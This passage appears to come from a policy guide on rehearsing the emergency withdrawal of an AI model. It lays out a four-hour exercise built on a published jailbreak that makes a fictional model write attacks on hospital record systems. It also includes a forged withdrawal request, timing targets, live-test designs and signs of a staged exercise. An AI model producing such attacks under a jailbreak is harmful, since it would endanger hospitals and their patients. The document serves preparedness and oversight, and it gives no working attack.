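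Evidence that big exercises improve real responses is much weaker. Participants who say they learned something may be right, but neither their reports nor attendance figures measure performance. The scenario and the players change between rounds, so a faster response may only mean that the problem was easier. Organisations that volunteer are probably already better prepared, and real emergencies are too rare and different for a fair comparison.

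An AI programme could do a little better by keeping one part of the exercise the same each time, such as reaching and verifying a duty officer. Organisers could also give a random half of the duty officers a practice call, then time everyone in an unannounced test a month later. With perhaps 40 officers across all the companies, only a large difference between the two groups would be detectable, but the test would still provide better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

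### A half-day exercise

The following exercise takes four hours. It concerns a fictional model with 100 million users, available through its developer's app, its API and one cloud service. Someone has published a jailbreak that makes the model write attacks on hospital record systems.

The players are two duty officers from the testing institute, the official who may request a withdrawal, the developer's duty officer with an engineer and a lawyer, and the cloud company's duty officer. Players stay in their own organisation's building and use the real directory and phones. Two organisers keep time and play everyone else. Every call and message starts with the word "exercise", and nobody touches a real model.

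After a 15-minute briefing at 9:00, the organisers introduce five events.

| Time | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | The institute receives a link to the jailbreak, with prompts but no proof that they work. | Call the developer now, or test first? |
| 9:45 | The developer receives a forged request to withdraw the model within 20 minutes. It has the right case number and a phone number for questions. | Act, or call back on the directory number? |
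| 10:15 | The institute reproduces the jailbreak and asks the developer to block all software security questions. A hospital network wants an exemption because its staff are using the model to repair the flaw. | Accept, refuse or offer a narrower measure? |
| 11:00 | A bank says attackers used the model to break in, and a minister's office wants a full withdrawal. At 11:20, the bank discovers that its own hired testers caused the alert. | Widen the measure before checking? Undo it afterwards? |
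| 11:45 | The clock jumps three days. The repair stops the jailbreak 300 times out of 300, but blocks 8 percent of harmless hospital requests. | Restore access? Who decides? |

The forged request arrives when the developer is expecting a real one, because a criminal would choose that moment. The duty officer should call the institute on the number in the directory, learn that nobody there has asked for a withdrawal, and report the forgery. The forged request has the correct case number, which means that someone has leaked it or broken into a system, so both sides need a new one before 10:15. The organisers should also watch how the developer treats the genuine request, because a team that has just caught a forgery may be so suspicious that it wastes an hour checking the real official.

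Reviewers should judge how players handled the false alarm by what the players knew at 11:05. Suspending a few suspicious accounts for 20 minutes may have been sensible even though the bank was wrong, but withdrawing the model from 100 million people on one unchecked report probably wasn't. In some rounds the bank's report should be true, or players will learn to ignore reports from banks.

The last event tests restoration, which was the slowest part of the Fable 5 case. If the players can't name the person who decides, the organisers should record that rather than supply a name.

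At 12:15 the players stop and compare their notes with the clock.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to reach a duty officer | First dial | Someone with authority to act answers | 10 |
| Minutes to verify the caller | That person answers | A second institute official confirms the request | 15 |
| Response to the forgery | Forged request arrives | Developer identifies it | No change to the service |
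| Minutes to agree on scope | Genuine request arrives | Both sides' written descriptions match | 60 |
| Minutes to stand down | Bank corrects its report | Every player knows, and any added measure has ended | 30 |
| Minutes to decide on restoration | Test results arrive | The decision-maker answers in writing | 30 |

The first two targets match the time budget for a withdrawal. The others are guesses that organisers should revise after the first round. To measure agreement on scope, each side separately writes down which model and routes the measure covers, which uses it blocks, who is exempt and when it ends. Timing continues until the two descriptions match, even if everyone has already agreed by phone.

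### Testing the real controls

In this exercise, participants make real calls but only describe the engineering steps. When the engineer says she can end access within an hour, the organisers can record only an estimate. They can't tell whether the switch works, whether the cloud company's copy of the model will stay available, or whether the one person who knows the procedure is on holiday.

A live test can start with unannounced calls at night. Next, the developer could put a small decoy model on every route, invite some test customers to use it, and withdraw it at the institute's request. The institute would send a prompt through each route every minute, much as Willison did with Fable 5, and record when the answers stop. It should also time how long it takes to restore the model.

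A decoy has few users, so it won't reveal every problem with withdrawing a popular model. Developers could learn more by rehearsing when they retire an old model, since customers already expect to lose it. They could use the emergency switch to end access and time how long each access route takes to close. Withdrawing a current model without warning would be the most realistic test, but it could harm the users the procedure is meant to protect.

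A live test that includes forged requests needs particular care. The company's lawyers and a senior official should know about it beforehand, the organisers should impersonate only people who have consented, and any player should be able to stop the test with a code word.

### Signs that an exercise was staged to succeed

Officials and companies both like to announce a successful exercise, so it is worth looking for signs that failure was impossible:

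- The players knew the exact time and the events, or the company replaced its usual night staff with its best people.
- Everyone sat in one room, so nobody had to find anybody. That suits a discussion, but the organisers shouldn't then claim to have tested the contacts.
- Every caller was genuine and every warning was true.
- The developer had no realistic chance to refuse, or the government's evidence was always convincing.
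- The people who wrote the plan also graded it.
- The published results consist of attendance and praise. CISA's announcement of the June 2024 exercise quotes ten company executives, all of them favourable. It came out the next day, so it could hardly have contained a full review. ANSSI's key figures include 57 press articles.
- No step failed, or nobody received a deadline for fixing the ones that did.

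A failed step in a first exercise is normal, and often the most useful result. If the cloud company's duty officer didn't answer, the organisers should publish that, without the phone number, and call again the next month.
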